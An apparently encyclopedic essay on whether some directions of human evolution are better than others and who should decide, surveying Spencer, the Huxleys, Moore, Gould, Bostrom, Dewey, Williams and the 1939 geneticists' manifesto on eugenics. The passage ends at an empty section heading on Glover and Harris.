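# Can one direction of evolution be better than another, and who should decide?

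## What it means to call one direction of evolution better

The ethics of directing human evolution is the study of whether some ways humanity could change over the coming generations are better than others, and who, if anyone, has the right to choose among them. Most people who work on it today are moral philosophers, but biologists took up the subject early, and the debate still uses much of their vocabulary. In *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy*, the biologist Julian Huxley (1946) wanted to distinguish desirable directions of evolution from undesirable ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) opened *The Future of Human Evolution* by asking whether we can trust evolution to take our species in a direction we would want.

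"Evolution" here covers lasting change in people's genes, in their culture and values, and in the kind of being that comes after them. The question has become practical because people have some influence over these changes. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation can already test their embryos' genes and choose which to implant, and schools and churches have been trying to shape the next generation's values for much longer.

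### What can change

Genes are the obvious place to start, although Julian Huxley thought that part of the human story was more or less at a standstill. Our inherited mental powers, he wrote, could not have changed appreciably since the cave-dwellers of the last Ice Age, and what evolved now was society, machines and ideas. DNA from old skeletons complicates the picture. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, looking for genetic variants whose frequency kept moving one way by more than migration and chance would explain. They found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of such selection above 99%. (It was still a small part of what went on. They attribute only about 2% of all the change in variant frequencies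 to it.)

They also found that combinations of variants associated with higher intelligence-test scores today became more common, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. They warn against reading much into this, because there are no test scores from the Bronze Age, the variants overlap heavily with ones that affect the risk of diabetes, and the data do not show which trait selection favoured. Human genes have changed, but we cannot tell from these data whether our inherited mental abilities have changed too.

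Culture changes faster than genes because people can learn it from one another within their lifetimes. Julian Huxley estimated that a major cultural change took roughly ten thousand years towards the end of the Old Stone Age, a century in historic times and a decade in his own time. Most of that change is in tools and know-how rather than values. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference with hunting. A people that works out a better way to hunt has found a new means to an existing end, whereas value change is a lasting change in what people care about for its own sake.

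People learn their values mainly from others, according to *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). Researchers track these values mostly through the World Values Survey, which has questioned some 450,000 people. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) describes earlier research on the United States which suggests that most shifts in opinion happen because young people who grew up in different conditions replace their elders. This means a society can reverse its values even if hardly any of its members change their minds. Gay rights seem to be an exception, because many adults did change their minds about them.

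Evolution can also change which kinds of beings exist. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi distinguishes a change in what the dominant actors prefer from a change in which type of actor is dominant. He and Bostrom both use the example of digital minds, which would run on computers. Engineers might build them from scratch, or might scan a human brain in fine detail and run the result as software, which is called "uploading". Such a mind could copy itself. Bostrom thinks a population of them might double in days or less, so selection could act on them far faster than on any creature that has to grow up before reproducing.

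### Why "fitter" does not mean "better"

Natural selection requires only that the members of a population differ, that they pass on some of their differences, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains it with Darwin's example of wolves. A wolf with longer legs catches more prey, starves less often and leaves more pups, which also have long legs, so the trait spreads. Fitness is, roughly, an organism's tendency to leave more descendants than its rivals in a given environment. The exact definition is still disputed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains. For instance, a line of animals that doubles every year will outgrow one that alternates between standing still and tripling, although both average two offspring, because over two years the first grows fourfold and the second only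 threefold. The dispute is about how to count descendants, and it does not consider whether they are happy, wise or kind to each other.

Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" has obscured the difference between being fit and being better ever since he coined it. Thomas Henry Huxley wrote in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894) that if the northern hemisphere cooled again, the plant kingdom might shrink to lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red, and those would then be the fittest. In an 1890 letter, which *Jungle versus Garden* quotes, he complained that many readers took "fittest" to mean "best" or "highest".

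The philosopher G. E. Moore took up the same point in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He said that what survives is only what is fittest to survive, and that the biological theory cannot show whether that is good or bad. Confusing survival with goodness, he wrote, had led people to suppose that "higher races" outlived "lower" ones such as the Native Americans. He summed up the evidence as "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

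Akbari and colleagues traced a variant in a human immune gene that rose very quickly, from almost nothing to about a fifth of all copies of the gene in 4,000 years. It succeeded by the measure of fitness, presumably because it protected its carriers against some infection. But people with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease, in which gluten provokes the immune system into damaging the gut. Another variant, in a gene called *TYK2*, rose from about zero to 9% between roughly 9,000 and 3,000 years ago and then fell back to 3%. Two copies of it make a person highly vulnerable to tuberculosis. The variant itself stayed the same, and the likeliest explanation for the reversal is that the diseases in circulation changed.

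*Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases* (2025) reports that genetic variants that bring on early puberty or early pregnancy also speed up ageing and raise the risk of diabetes and dementia.

A trait that helps its bearer live and have children often does the bearer some good, so one could reply that these are side effects. But the link is not reliable. Some genes spread by biasing which copies get into sperm or eggs, with no benefit to the organism that carries them. And almost nobody measures their life by the number of their descendants. Bostrom points out that a man who wanted to maximise his offspring should donate to as many sperm banks as he can, and very few men regret not doing so.

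Practices can be fit in much the same sense as genes. Assadi's example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer. The change was probably for the worse for the early farmers. It is much harder to say whether it was worse for everyone who has lived since, and neither question can be answered just from the fact that the farmers won.

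### Directions, targets and boundaries

People who disagree about where humanity should go are often making different kinds of claims. Some favor a direction, meaning more of something (such as knowledge) or less of something (such as suffering), with no end point. Julian Huxley's idea of progress was like this, since he required every advance to allow for later ones. Others favor a target, meaning an end state or a definite set of traits, such as a population free of some inherited disease. It makes sense to say that we have reached a target and should stop. Still others set a boundary, which rules out some outcomes without ranking the rest.

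Bostrom describes a future that most people would put beyond such a boundary. Uploaded minds compete for work and hire specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then their talking, and eventually their decision-making. Those who insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result may be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious being in it, so that "there would be nobody there to benefit". Complexity increases throughout, so someone whose only standard was a direction, "more complexity", would have to call this progress.

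A person can consistently accept one of these claims without accepting the others. Someone may be sure that consciousness must not die out but have no opinion on whether their great-great-grandchildren should be cleverer than they are. Someone else may want knowledge to keep growing but think that any fixed picture of the ideal human is dangerous.

### Standard, authority and steering

Writers on this subject tend to run three questions together. The first is by what standard one future is better than another. The second is who has the authority to apply a standard in a way that binds other people, including people not yet born. The third is whether anyone can deliberately change the course that evolution would otherwise take.

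Farming illustrates how people could know which way of life is better and still lack the right or the power to impose it. Suppose a few foragers had known for certain that theirs was the better life. They would still have needed some right to forbid their neighbours to plant, and with Stone Age means they could not have enforced the ban beyond the next valley. Assadi calls this kind of outcome an "evolutionary future", meaning one that competition produces and that almost no one would have chosen. He deliberately does not define it as bad. The fact that nobody steered towards a future describes only how it came about, and we still need a standard to judge whether it is worth having.

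Choosing a standard for "better" raises the further question of whether value judgements can be true regardless of what anyone thinks. Moral realism holds that some are, while subjectivism holds that their truth depends on the attitudes of those who judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond, which is carbon whatever we believe but is worth $1,000 only because of what people think it is worth. For a subjectivist, "this future is better" is more like the claim about the diamond's price. It can still be true, and people can know it, just as they can know what a diamond costs.

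Both words have other uses in philosophy. The same entry uses "non-objectivism" rather than "subjectivism" for the broad view, because specialists often keep "subjectivism" for the narrower theory that a moral judgement reports the speaker's own attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) counts as realists all who think that moral claims purport to state facts and that some of them are true. On that account, only some versions of realism add that moral facts are independent of human thought.

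### Three futures

An example makes it easier to see what turns on all this. Imagine that humanity could end up in one of three ways.

| | Who lives there | How many | Well-being of each | Achievements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | People much like us | 10 billion | 6 | Much like ours |
| Future B | Altered people | 5 billion | 9 | The greatest of the three |
| Future C | Digital successors | 1 trillion | 1, if they are conscious | Considerable |

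A life at zero on the well-being scale is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, so a life at 1 is only just worth having. There is a 10% chance that the digital successors in Future C are conscious. If they are not, nobody there has any well-being, good or bad, and Future C is Bostrom's empty society with a trillion working machines in it. All these numbers are invented examples, not forecasts. They are meant to show that standards that seem sensible can rank the three futures differently, and that a vote on them helps less than one might hope.

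Writers on the subject have taken four main positions. Some hold that evolution itself shows which direction is better and that people should carry it further. Others think people should choose the direction by their own values. A third group argues that no one should set a direction for their descendants. A fourth would let parents and communities choose for themselves, with nobody deciding for humanity as a whole.

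## The view that evolution itself shows the better direction

Herbert Spencer and Julian Huxley both believed that the history of life already contains a standard for human evolution, so nobody has to invent one. They claimed that one trend in that history is an improvement, that biology can identify it, and that people ought to carry it further. They did not mean that whatever survives is good. Neither man would have called a tapeworm an advance, although tapeworms survive very well.

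### Spencer on evolved conduct

Spencer set out his version in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). By "conduct" he meant acts that an organism adjusts to ends. He thought that conduct evolves much as bodies do, with an animal's acts doing more at each step to secure its life. An infusorian, a microscopic water creature, swims about at random until it bumps into food or a predator. A rotifer, which is slightly larger, sweeps food in with its cilia, anchors itself by its tail and shrinks away from harm. A cod has to lay a million eggs for two to reach breeding age, while an elephant can smell food from far off and fight back when attacked.

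Spencer multiplied the length of a life by its "breadth", meaning the amount of activity in it. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, but the cuttlefish does far more in its time. He also counted the effects on other lives. Even a hawk that hunts perfectly kills many birds, and he took this to show that its conduct is not fully evolved. In his view, conduct is fully evolved only when creatures can pursue their ends without getting in each other's way, which among humans requires permanent peace, and it is better still when they help one another.

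He then argued that this is roughly what we already mean by "good". In his view, a good knife cuts, and a good person keeps themselves and others alive and well. A reviewer in The Spectator wrote in 1880 that, on this account, we call relatively more evolved conduct good and relatively less evolved conduct bad.

Spencer's doctrine is gentler than his reputation suggests. In an early book he wrote of people too weak to survive that "it is best they should die". But James Fieser (2001) explains in *Moral Philosophy through the Ages* that Spencer later accepted a duty to help the sick and the poor. He expected people to become steadily more altruistic, until each took care to leave others some chances to be generous. Michael Ruse (1999) points out in *Evolutionary Ethics* that Spencer also thought parents pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Biologists were turning against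 that theory by the end of the nineteenth century, and without it there is much less reason to expect people who practise kindness to have kinder descendants.

### Julian Huxley's marks of progress

Julian Huxley had better biology to work with, and he helped to join Darwin's theory of natural selection to Mendel's genetics. His Oxford lecture *Evolutionary Ethics* (1943) answered his grandfather, Thomas Henry Huxley, who had argued there half a century earlier that morality often has to fight evolution. Julian thought the conflict would disappear if one looked at evolution as a whole, from stars to societies, and treated ethics as one of its products.

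In his UNESCO paper three years later, Huxley wanted the organisation to test its policies against "the touchstone of evolutionary progress". He recognised progress by five marks.

| Mark of progress | Where Huxley found it | Can a biologist recognise it without deciding what is worth having? |
|---|---|---|
| More complex organisation | Throughout evolution | Largely |
| More control over the environment, and more independence of it | Living things and human societies | Largely |
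| Greater mental capacity (knowledge, emotion, purpose) | Later animals and humans | Partly |
| Better understanding and attainment of intrinsic values | Humans only | No |
| Never closing off further advance | Throughout evolution | Only after deciding what counts as an advance |

He did not weigh these equally. He wrote that control over nature and complexity in a society had no value in themselves, although further progress seemed to need them. In his view, once humans appear, attaining intrinsic values (things worth having for their own sake) becomes the most important mark of progress.

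Most evolutionary trends lack the last mark, which is room for further major change. The ancestors of horses got better at one way of life over tens of millions of years, and Huxley thought that such a lineage inevitably reaches a point where no further major change is possible. The reptiles that gave rise to mammals and the mammals that gave rise to humans had improved all round, so large changes could still follow. Huxley counted only trends of that kind as progress. He could therefore agree with his grandfather that lichens would be the fittest plants on a frozen earth and still deny that they were an advance.

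But we usually find out which trends were open only afterwards. In *A Vast Parable* (1953), a review of Huxley's book *Evolution in Action* for The Spectator, the poet Stephen Spender retold the book's account of how mammals made little headway for fifty million years while reptiles spread into one form after another. A biologist observing them then would probably have thought the reptiles more promising.

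In the same book Huxley reduced his standard to a rule: "Anything which permits or promotes open development is right", and anything that restricts it is wrong. Spender objected that if evolutionary selection is the final test, one could argue that Stalin was more moral than Huxley. The objection is a little unfair, since Stalin closed off a great deal of development. But his admirers said he was opening it up on an enormous scale, and the rule does not specify which kinds of development count.

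Huxley was confident that his standard could settle political questions. He argued that humans progress by adding to a common pool of ideas, and that one pool is more efficient than several hostile ones. He concluded that evolution gives an "unequivocal answer" in favour of uniting the world politically.

### Values as a product of selection

Other writers started from the origin of our values. In *The Ethical Animal* (1960), the British geneticist and embryologist C. H. Waddington argued that people get most of what they know through culture, which a small child can receive only by accepting a good deal on authority. He thought that the same readiness to accept authority gives the child a sense of right and wrong. He concluded that the function of moral beliefs is to make human evolution possible, and that we can judge a moral code by how well it does this. He compared this to judging a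 diet by whether it produces healthy growth, regardless of what the eater likes.

The comparison works for diets because nearly everyone already wants to be healthy. But a moral code can pass on cruelty as efficiently as kindness. If Waddington replies that a code must also carry human evolution in a better direction, we need a standard for "better" and have to return to Huxley's list.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more detailed account of how selection could produce values at all. An animal that relied on natural selection to teach it about poison would learn by dying. Instead it tastes something bitter and spits it out. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling this sense of taste a "vicarious selector", because it rejects the berry before selection can reject the animal. Bacteria have something similar: a bacterium that senses less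 food or more poison than before changes direction. More recent selectors work further ahead. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and the sight of a thorn bush lets it avoid the pain altogether. On this account an organism's instinctive values are its inner representation of the demands of natural selection. (Heylighen's larger aim is to argue that language models, which did not evolve in this way, have no inherent values. One can accept what he says about animals without accepting that.)

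This helps explain why our values are not arbitrary, but it does not show that they are right. Some sweet fruits are poisonous, and selection reliably removes only the mistakes that animals make systematically. Although Heylighen derives our values from selection, he does not approve of everything it has produced. He holds that it also promotes selfishness. He thinks the instinct for dominance that creates pecking orders in other social animals also explains why people compete for wealth and power, and why history has so many coups and poisonings. In his view, morality also requires explicit reasoning about how our actions affect other people.

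Selection favours different traits in different conditions, so anyone who takes it as a guide must also choose which conditions count. Bostrom argues that human desires no longer match the conditions we live in. If technology and society somehow stayed as they are now, he thinks people would probably evolve desires better suited to those conditions, such as a direct wish for many descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control. In a more competitive future, the winners might be those who did nothing but drab, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Selection favoured a taste for jokes, music and friendship in our ancestors' circumstances, but it might remove that taste in our descendants'.

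Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries about nearly the opposite, that selection among cultures has become too weak. In his essays on "cultural drift" he argues that the world once had many small cultures, and that war, famine and disease destroyed those whose norms worked badly enough. Now a few large, rich cultures share many of their values and change them quickly, and little removes the mistakes. His main example is birth rates too low to maintain the population.

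Hanson mostly treats adaptiveness, meaning how well a culture's norms help it to last and spread, as a condition for preserving whatever else we care about, though he can sound as if it is his standard for judging cultures. A culture that dies out will not carry on anything we value, but a person can accept this and still judge cultures by something else. At times he seems to make a stronger claim, that past selection is our best reason to trust the values we inherited, and that this reason no longer applies to values that have changed without selection. But past selection shows only that the societies holding those values lasted and spread, and slaveholding societies did so for thousands of years.

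Hanson appeals to evolution to warn of what happens when humanity's traditions merge, whereas Huxley appealed to it to argue that humanity should merge them.

### Moore's objection

According to *Evolutionary Ethics in the Twentieth Century* (2010), philosophers usually think that G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* ended evolutionary ethics in 1903. One of Moore's two arguments concerns a gap in Spencer's reasoning, and the other, if it works, rules out every theory of the same type.

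In *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore criticized Spencer for moving from "more evolved" to "better" without an argument. Spencer's opening chapters try to show that some conduct is more evolved than other conduct. He then announces that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative. Moore allowed that more evolved conduct may well be better, but he thought this was a separate claim that needed its own argument.

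In his next chapter, Spencer adds the premise that life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain. Moore pointed out that this changes the theory completely, because pleasure becomes the standard and the degree of evolution is at most a sign of where to find it. The sign is reliable only if more evolved conduct is always more pleasant on the whole, which would be extremely hard to prove.

Spencer also didn't consistently judge by pleasure alone. He held that more life is better than less so long as it contains some surplus of pleasure. But a small amount of very enjoyable life can contain more pleasure than a large amount that is barely worth living. On the scale used for the three futures, a million people at 9 have more total well-being than five million people at 1. Someone who cared only about pleasure would choose the million, even though the five million would be better under Spencer's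 rule. Moore suspected that Spencer still thought more evolved life was better just because it was more evolved.

The general argument comes earlier in *Principia Ethica*, and philosophers call it the open question argument. Applied to Spencer, the argument is that if "good" meant "more evolved", anyone who asked "this way of life is more evolved, but is it good?" would only be asking whether a more evolved way of life is more evolved. But people who fully understand both expressions can wonder whether a more evolved way of life is good, and they can disagree about the answer without misusing a word. So "good" does not mean "more evolved". Moore believed that the same test defeats every attempt to define "good" in other terms, including "pleasant", and he concluded that goodness is a simple quality that nobody can define.

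The argument does not establish that conclusion. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance, so goodness could likewise be identical to some natural property even if "good" does not mean the same as the term for that property.

This does not save Spencer's argument, though. Chemists could already recognise water before they found out what it was made of. To discover that goodness is evolutionary advance, an evolutionist must likewise be able to recognise good things first, and then check whether they are the more evolved ones. Spencer never checked, and checking requires a standard of goodness that does not come from evolution.

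### The values already in Huxley's list

Huxley's view is harder to refute than Spencer's because his criteria for progress do not depend on defining "good" as "more evolved". But one of these criteria is the understanding and attainment of intrinsic values. Nobody can tell whether people have got better at attaining these values without knowing which things are valuable in themselves, which is a large part of what we were supposed to learn from studying evolution.

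Without this mark, Future C could be the best of the three by the remaining marks whether or not anyone there is conscious, because its digital successors could have the most complex organisation, the most control over their surroundings and plenty of room to develop further. To object to an unconscious Future C, Huxley would have to appeal to intrinsic values, or to the capacity for emotion that he included under mental capacity. He could give good reasons for caring about both, but those reasons would not come from the fossil record.

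The same thing happens in one of Huxley's own examples. He says that medicine may increase the number of people in an area while reducing their opportunities to enjoy life, and that this would be wrong by the criterion of evolutionary direction. But enjoyment of life is not one of the five marks. He plainly thought it mattered, and most people would agree, but it has little to do with the trend towards complexity and control.

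Huxley might answer that the appreciation of values itself evolved, so historians can trace its growth. He gives the spread of romantic love and the love of landscape as examples. But historians can also trace the growth of enthusiasm for racial purity, which he condemned. Thomas Henry Huxley had argued long before that immoral sentiments evolved no less than moral ones.

### Is there a trend at all?

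Ruse describes how readily people have found support for their own politics in evolution. German evolutionists used it to argue for military strength, and Spencer used it to argue against military strength. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie thought it supported competition, while Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought it supported socialism. Two American palaeontologists, Alpheus Hyatt and Edward Drinker Cope, opposed votes for women on evolutionary grounds, and Wallace replied, in effect, that there would be no progress until women took charge.

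Disagreement alone does not refute a theory, but it is hard to imagine a fossil that would have settled any of these disputes. George Gaylord Simpson, a palaeontologist and friend of Julian Huxley, also believed in progress. He concluded that we read progress into the fossil record by using our own standards.

Complexity looks more promising, because biologists can measure it by counting things like types of cell or limb. The earliest organisms were simple and some of today's have brains, but biologists disagree about why. Something may drive lineages to become more complex, such as a tendency for complex organisms to outcompete simple ones. Or lineages may gain and lose complexity at random, and the most complex ones have become more so only because life began near the minimum and could hardly get simpler. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued for the random explanation in *Full House*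 (1996).

Suppose, for example, that sixteen lineages start at level 0, the lowest level of complexity at which life is possible. In each round, half the lineages at every level go up one step and the other half go down one, except that at level 0 the other half stay where they are. After four rounds, there are six lineages at level 0, four each at levels 1 and 2, and one each at levels 3 and 4. The most complex lineage has risen from 0 to 4 and the average from 0 to about 1.2, although nothing favoured going up. The most common level is still 0. Gould thought that life looks much like this, since most organisms are still bacteria.

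Daniel McShea, a palaeobiologist, called the two kinds of trend "driven" and "passive" and worked out ways to tell them apart. If something drives complexity upwards, descendants should be more complex than their ancestors more often than they are simpler. In 1993 he compared the backbones of several groups of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no such tendency. But Sarah Adamowicz, Andy Purvis and Matthew Wills reported in 2008 that crustaceans had evolved more specialised sets of limbs in many separate lineages, which looks driven. According to Ruse, Richard Dawkins also defends a kind of progress, because he thinks that evolution has become better at producing new adaptations and keeps its gains. Some kinds of complexity may be driven in some groups but not others.

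### A past that was bound to look successful

Many people trust evolution to keep making progress because it has already gone from bacteria to people who can enjoy music. Bostrom calls this the "Panglossian view" and offers two objections, one of which concerns what observers are able to see.

Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone evolves who can wonder about it. The inhabitants of the remaining 0.1% would still find an unbroken run of success in their past, just as they would if success were common. Finding such a run in our own past therefore gives us no reason to think that success is common.

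Some philosophers would dispute that, because they hold that your own existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers, and so for theories on which life usually succeeds. The selection effect also hides only the failures on the way to creatures like us. It does not hide what happened to crustaceans, so lineages that did not lead to humans are better evidence for a general trend than our own ancestry is. Bostrom himself thinks that a careful enough study of evolutionary history might overcome the problem.

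He also objects that, even if the rise of intelligent life was inevitable, the trend that produced it could stop or lead to something like his society of unconscious machines.

### Evolution as evidence about what suits us

Defenders of the view can make the more modest claim that evolution gives us evidence about what is good for beings like us, without holding that it defines what is good. Moore left room for this position. He said that if pleasure were the only good, and Spencer could show that it always increased with evolution, this would be a valuable contribution to ethics. Others, such as the philosopher Sharon Street, think the evolutionary origin of our values casts doubt on the idea that they track independent moral truths.

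*Evolution to Autonomy* develops a version of this reply. Most species adapt to one way of life, but humans adapt by staying flexible. We have hands that can use tools, a larynx suited to speech and a very long childhood in which to learn, and together these let us choose among many courses of action. The article concludes that autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, is the natural goal of human development. People's aims differ enormously, but nearly everyone needs autonomy to pursue them.

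This argument relies on facts about a single species, so it does not need the whole history of life to have a direction. Neither Gould's point about bacteria nor Bostrom's point about dead planets refutes it. But calling autonomy our natural goal still goes too far. Humans also evolved to seek status and, if Waddington was right, to accept authority, and the article needs some reason for ranking autonomy above these. *Evolution to Autonomy* itself quotes the historian Paul Lawrence Farber, who complained that evolutionary foundations for ethics either beg the question or are too general to mean anything.

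The modest version is still useful. The long human childhood is good evidence that children need years of care and teaching, and a society planned without them would probably harm children. Such evidence can show that a scheme for improving humanity is wrong about what people need. It is less helpful when our needs and loyalties conflict. Fieser reports that the biologist E. O. Wilson thought evolution had left us permanently torn between ourselves, our families and our tribes, with nothing in our biology to resolve the conflict.

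It also becomes weaker as people change. The inhabitants of Future A can learn a good deal about how to live from what we know about human nature, but that knowledge is much less useful for deciding whether to turn their descendants into the altered people of Future B, who might thrive on a life that would make us miserable.

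## The view that people should choose the target by their own values

People who doubt that evolution contains a standard can apply their own. They decide what is worth having, then try to change human beings or the conditions they live in to produce more of it. Thomas Henry Huxley made the best-known argument for this view in a lecture at Oxford in 1893, although he distrusted the kind of programme that people later built on it.

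### Huxley's garden

Huxley used "cosmic process" to mean the course of nature, which among living things is chiefly the struggle for existence. He told his audience that this process had no relation to moral ends. The struggle rewards ruthless self-assertion, which decent people mostly try to restrain in themselves. Since "fittest" did not mean "best", he proposed that society instead aim to make as many people as possible fit to survive. He said that societies make moral progress by combating the cosmic process.

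An early reviewer of Huxley's lecture, writing in The Athenaeum, asked whether the ethical process was part of the cosmic process and, if not, where it had come from (quoted in Goslee 2004, *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*). Huxley could hardly say that it came from outside nature, since he had argued for thirty years that people were as much a product of nature as weeds. Goslee thinks the reviews put so much pressure on Huxley that the Prolegomena, the long introduction he published in 1894, is closer to a rebuttal of the lecture than an introduction to it.

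Huxley answered in the Prolegomena that people can oppose the rest of nature even though they are part of it, and he used a garden as his example. A few years earlier, someone had walled off a patch of the Sussex downs near his house, dug up the native plants and put in others. The gardener and everything he does are products of nature, but if he stopped work, weeds would choke his plants, and in a century or two little would remain except the foundations of the walls. Every breeze likewise strains a bridge, although the engineers who built it are also products of evolution. Huxley wrote that he was "sorry for logic" if it ruled out one part of nature opposing another.

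On the downs, hundreds of seedlings compete for the space one needs, and those that suit the conditions survive. In the garden, the gardener changes the conditions to suit the plants he wants. Selection continues there, because he keeps the varieties closest to his ideal and destroys the rest, which is how people turned wild kale into cabbage. So living things can change toward the gardener's ideal without any struggle for existence.

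Huxley then imagined a human society run on these lines. A shipload of English colonists settles in Tasmania under an administrator as far above them in intelligence as they are above their cattle. The administrator clears away the native rivals, including the people. Huxley shows little unease about this, although the Tasmanians plainly did not share the standard that makes the colony a "garden". The administrator supplies houses, drains and laws, and he breeds from the brave, the industrious and the cooperative. But the better he does his job, the faster the colonists multiply, until the land cannot feed them. If he kept treating the colony as a garden, he would then start weeding out the incurably ill, the infirm old and the surplus infants.

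Huxley thought no human being had the intelligence to choose which people should be removed. He also thought the attempt would destroy what holds a society together, because people who got used to disposing of the weak would lose their sympathy for others. Without sympathy, he thought, they would have no conscience and would only calculate their own interests.

That leaves laws, education and public opinion as the tools for improving society. Yet Huxley also said in the lecture that much might be done to change human nature, since people had already turned a relative of the wolf into the sheepdog. The example is awkward for him, because people produced the sheepdog by the same kind of breeding that he ruled out for humans.

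### Stephen and Dewey

The critic Leslie Stephen replied within three months in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, arguing that the struggle in nature was never a war of each against all. Wolves depend on sheep, and a young bird would die if its mother did not risk her life for it. Human beings extended these "tacit alliances" from the family to the tribe and then to the state. Morality proper begins when people want others to be happy for those others' sake, and Stephen granted that this was a new principle. But he thought it mostly leads to conduct that already benefited the group, so he called it a development of the old process rather than a reversal.

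Stephen wanted morality to "humanise the struggle" by reducing the losers' suffering and rewarding qualities that are useful to everyone. This resembles Huxley's view, but Stephen said he would reject any rule of conduct that weakened the vitality of the race, and that charity which supports a "degraded class" is immoral for that reason. He defended looking after a delicate child partly because the child might turn out to be a Newton or a Keats, and partly because the child would be too feeble to have children. He also suggested that America was better with twenty million "civilised whites" than with a million Native Americans, though he called the methods of conquest detestable. Stephen put morality back into nature, but he ended up judging it by a people's success in holding its own, the test Huxley had objected to.

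The American philosopher John Dewey's reply, written a few years later, after Huxley's death, is the better one. He pointed out that the gardener uses one part of nature, such as water from elsewhere, to control another part, rather than opposing nature as a whole. The gardener's plants are foreign only to that plot. Dewey applied the same reasoning to the word "fit". Huxley's lichens would be the fittest plants on a frozen earth only because of the conditions there. People's conditions include other people, with their laws, habits and ideals, so a ruthless man who might have been fit in the jungle could be quite unfit for a town.

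Dewey imagined an early tribe debating whether to kill its sick and old members to gain an advantage in war. A leader argues against it because caring for them will teach the tribe to plan ahead and make its members loyal to one another, and no tribe without those habits could defeat it. If he is right, kindness is admirable and also helps a tribe in the struggle for existence.

Dewey would sometimes be right, but he went further. He said that our only standard of the best is what maintains existing conditions as a whole, including social ones, and that the unfit are in practice the antisocial. An abolitionist in a slaveholding society is antisocial. Dewey could answer that fitness includes being ready for coming changes, and that slavery was going to end. But people in 1800 did not know it would end, and slavery would have been just as wrong if it had lasted another thousand years.

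Much of this dispute is about the word "nature". Stephen and Dewey were right that morality came from nature, as Huxley more or less conceded. But it doesn't follow that we can learn what to aim at from success in nature, however broadly we understand it.

### Williams's verdict on nature

George C. Williams, who helped to shape the modern theory of natural selection, thought Huxley had judged evolution too mildly. In *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective* (1988), he objected to the phrase "moral indifference". He wrote that it might describe lightning, but that a rattlesnake has weapons precisely designed to produce a victim. He called natural selection a process for maximising short-sighted selfishness.

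By then biologists had much more evidence than Huxley did. Among other examples, Williams described langurs, monkeys that often live in groups of related females with one dominant male. When a new male takes over, he tries to kill the unweaned infants, which makes their mothers fertile sooner. A mother who loses her infant soon mates with its killer. Selection favours even this behaviour in her sons, since a son who kills infants in another group gives her more grandchildren than one who doesn't. Williams also noted that people who watch a wild animal population for a thousand hours usually record a death from fighting between neighbours. In Houston, which apparently had the highest murder rate of any large American city at the time, someone would have had to watch ten residents for three centuries to have a good chance of seeing one murder.

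He thought selection between groups was no better. If some groups spread because others die out, he argued, preferring this to selection between individuals is like preferring systematic genocide to random murder.

Some philosophers think "immoral" is the wrong word for a process that nobody is responsible for. Williams said he meant it as pacifists do when they call war immoral, because it regularly produces results they find repugnant. The choice of word matters little, since humans are judging either way. His evidence clearly shows how far selection can depart from what we value, but it is less useful for choosing a target. Williams proposed that what is the case in the biological world "normally ought not" to be, but mothers also feed their young in the biological world, so we need some other standard to identify the exceptions.

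### The geneticists' manifesto

In September 1939, the journal Nature printed a statement by some twenty biologists, who were responding to an American science news service's question about how the world's population could be improved most effectively genetically. The main author was the American geneticist Hermann Muller, whose own copy survives under the title *Muller's Geneticists Manifesto with note and signatories* (1939). Julian Huxley and C. H. Waddington both signed it, which suggests that neither expected evolution to improve the population without human help.

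Most of the statement is about society. The signatories said that nobody could compare people's inherited abilities while some grew up rich and others poor, so equal opportunity had to come first. They also wanted an end to race prejudice, economic security for parents, and legal birth control. After that, people could begin to select deliberately if they agreed on a direction. The signatories proposed three objectives: health, intelligence, and a temperament inclined to fellow-feeling. They contrasted this temperament with the qualities that bring personal "success" as most people then understood it.

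This target is openly based on the values of a particular group of people, and several of the signatories were socialists. Someone who thought that ambition had done more for the world than fellow-feeling would have written a different third objective, and genetics could not have shown which was right. Geneticists also disagreed about whether to have such a programme. In *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues describe how they were far from unanimous about eugenics, which by then included compulsory sterilisation by several governments.

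Muller opposed compulsory eugenics. *Hermann Joseph Muller* (Carlson, 2009) describes him as best known for founding radiation genetics, for which he won a Nobel Prize in 1946. He worried that civilisation protects people from natural selection and so lets harmful mutations build up. In *Out of the Night* (1936), he argued that society had to become cooperative before it could do anything about this. According to Indiana University Libraries, he remained a committed eugenicist all his life but relied on voluntary methods such as sperm donation, and the traits he most wanted to promote were intelligence and kindness.

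Time's *Frozen Fatherhood* reports that after the war he proposed a bank of frozen sperm for men about to receive unusual doses of radiation, which might lead to "completely planned fatherhood", especially for couples who were infertile or had doubtful genes. He thought that dictation by politicians, physicians or geneticists would tend to defeat itself. Someone must still choose the donors in a voluntary scheme, though, and couples can pick only from the men whose sperm is in the bank.

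### Glover and Harris on enhancement

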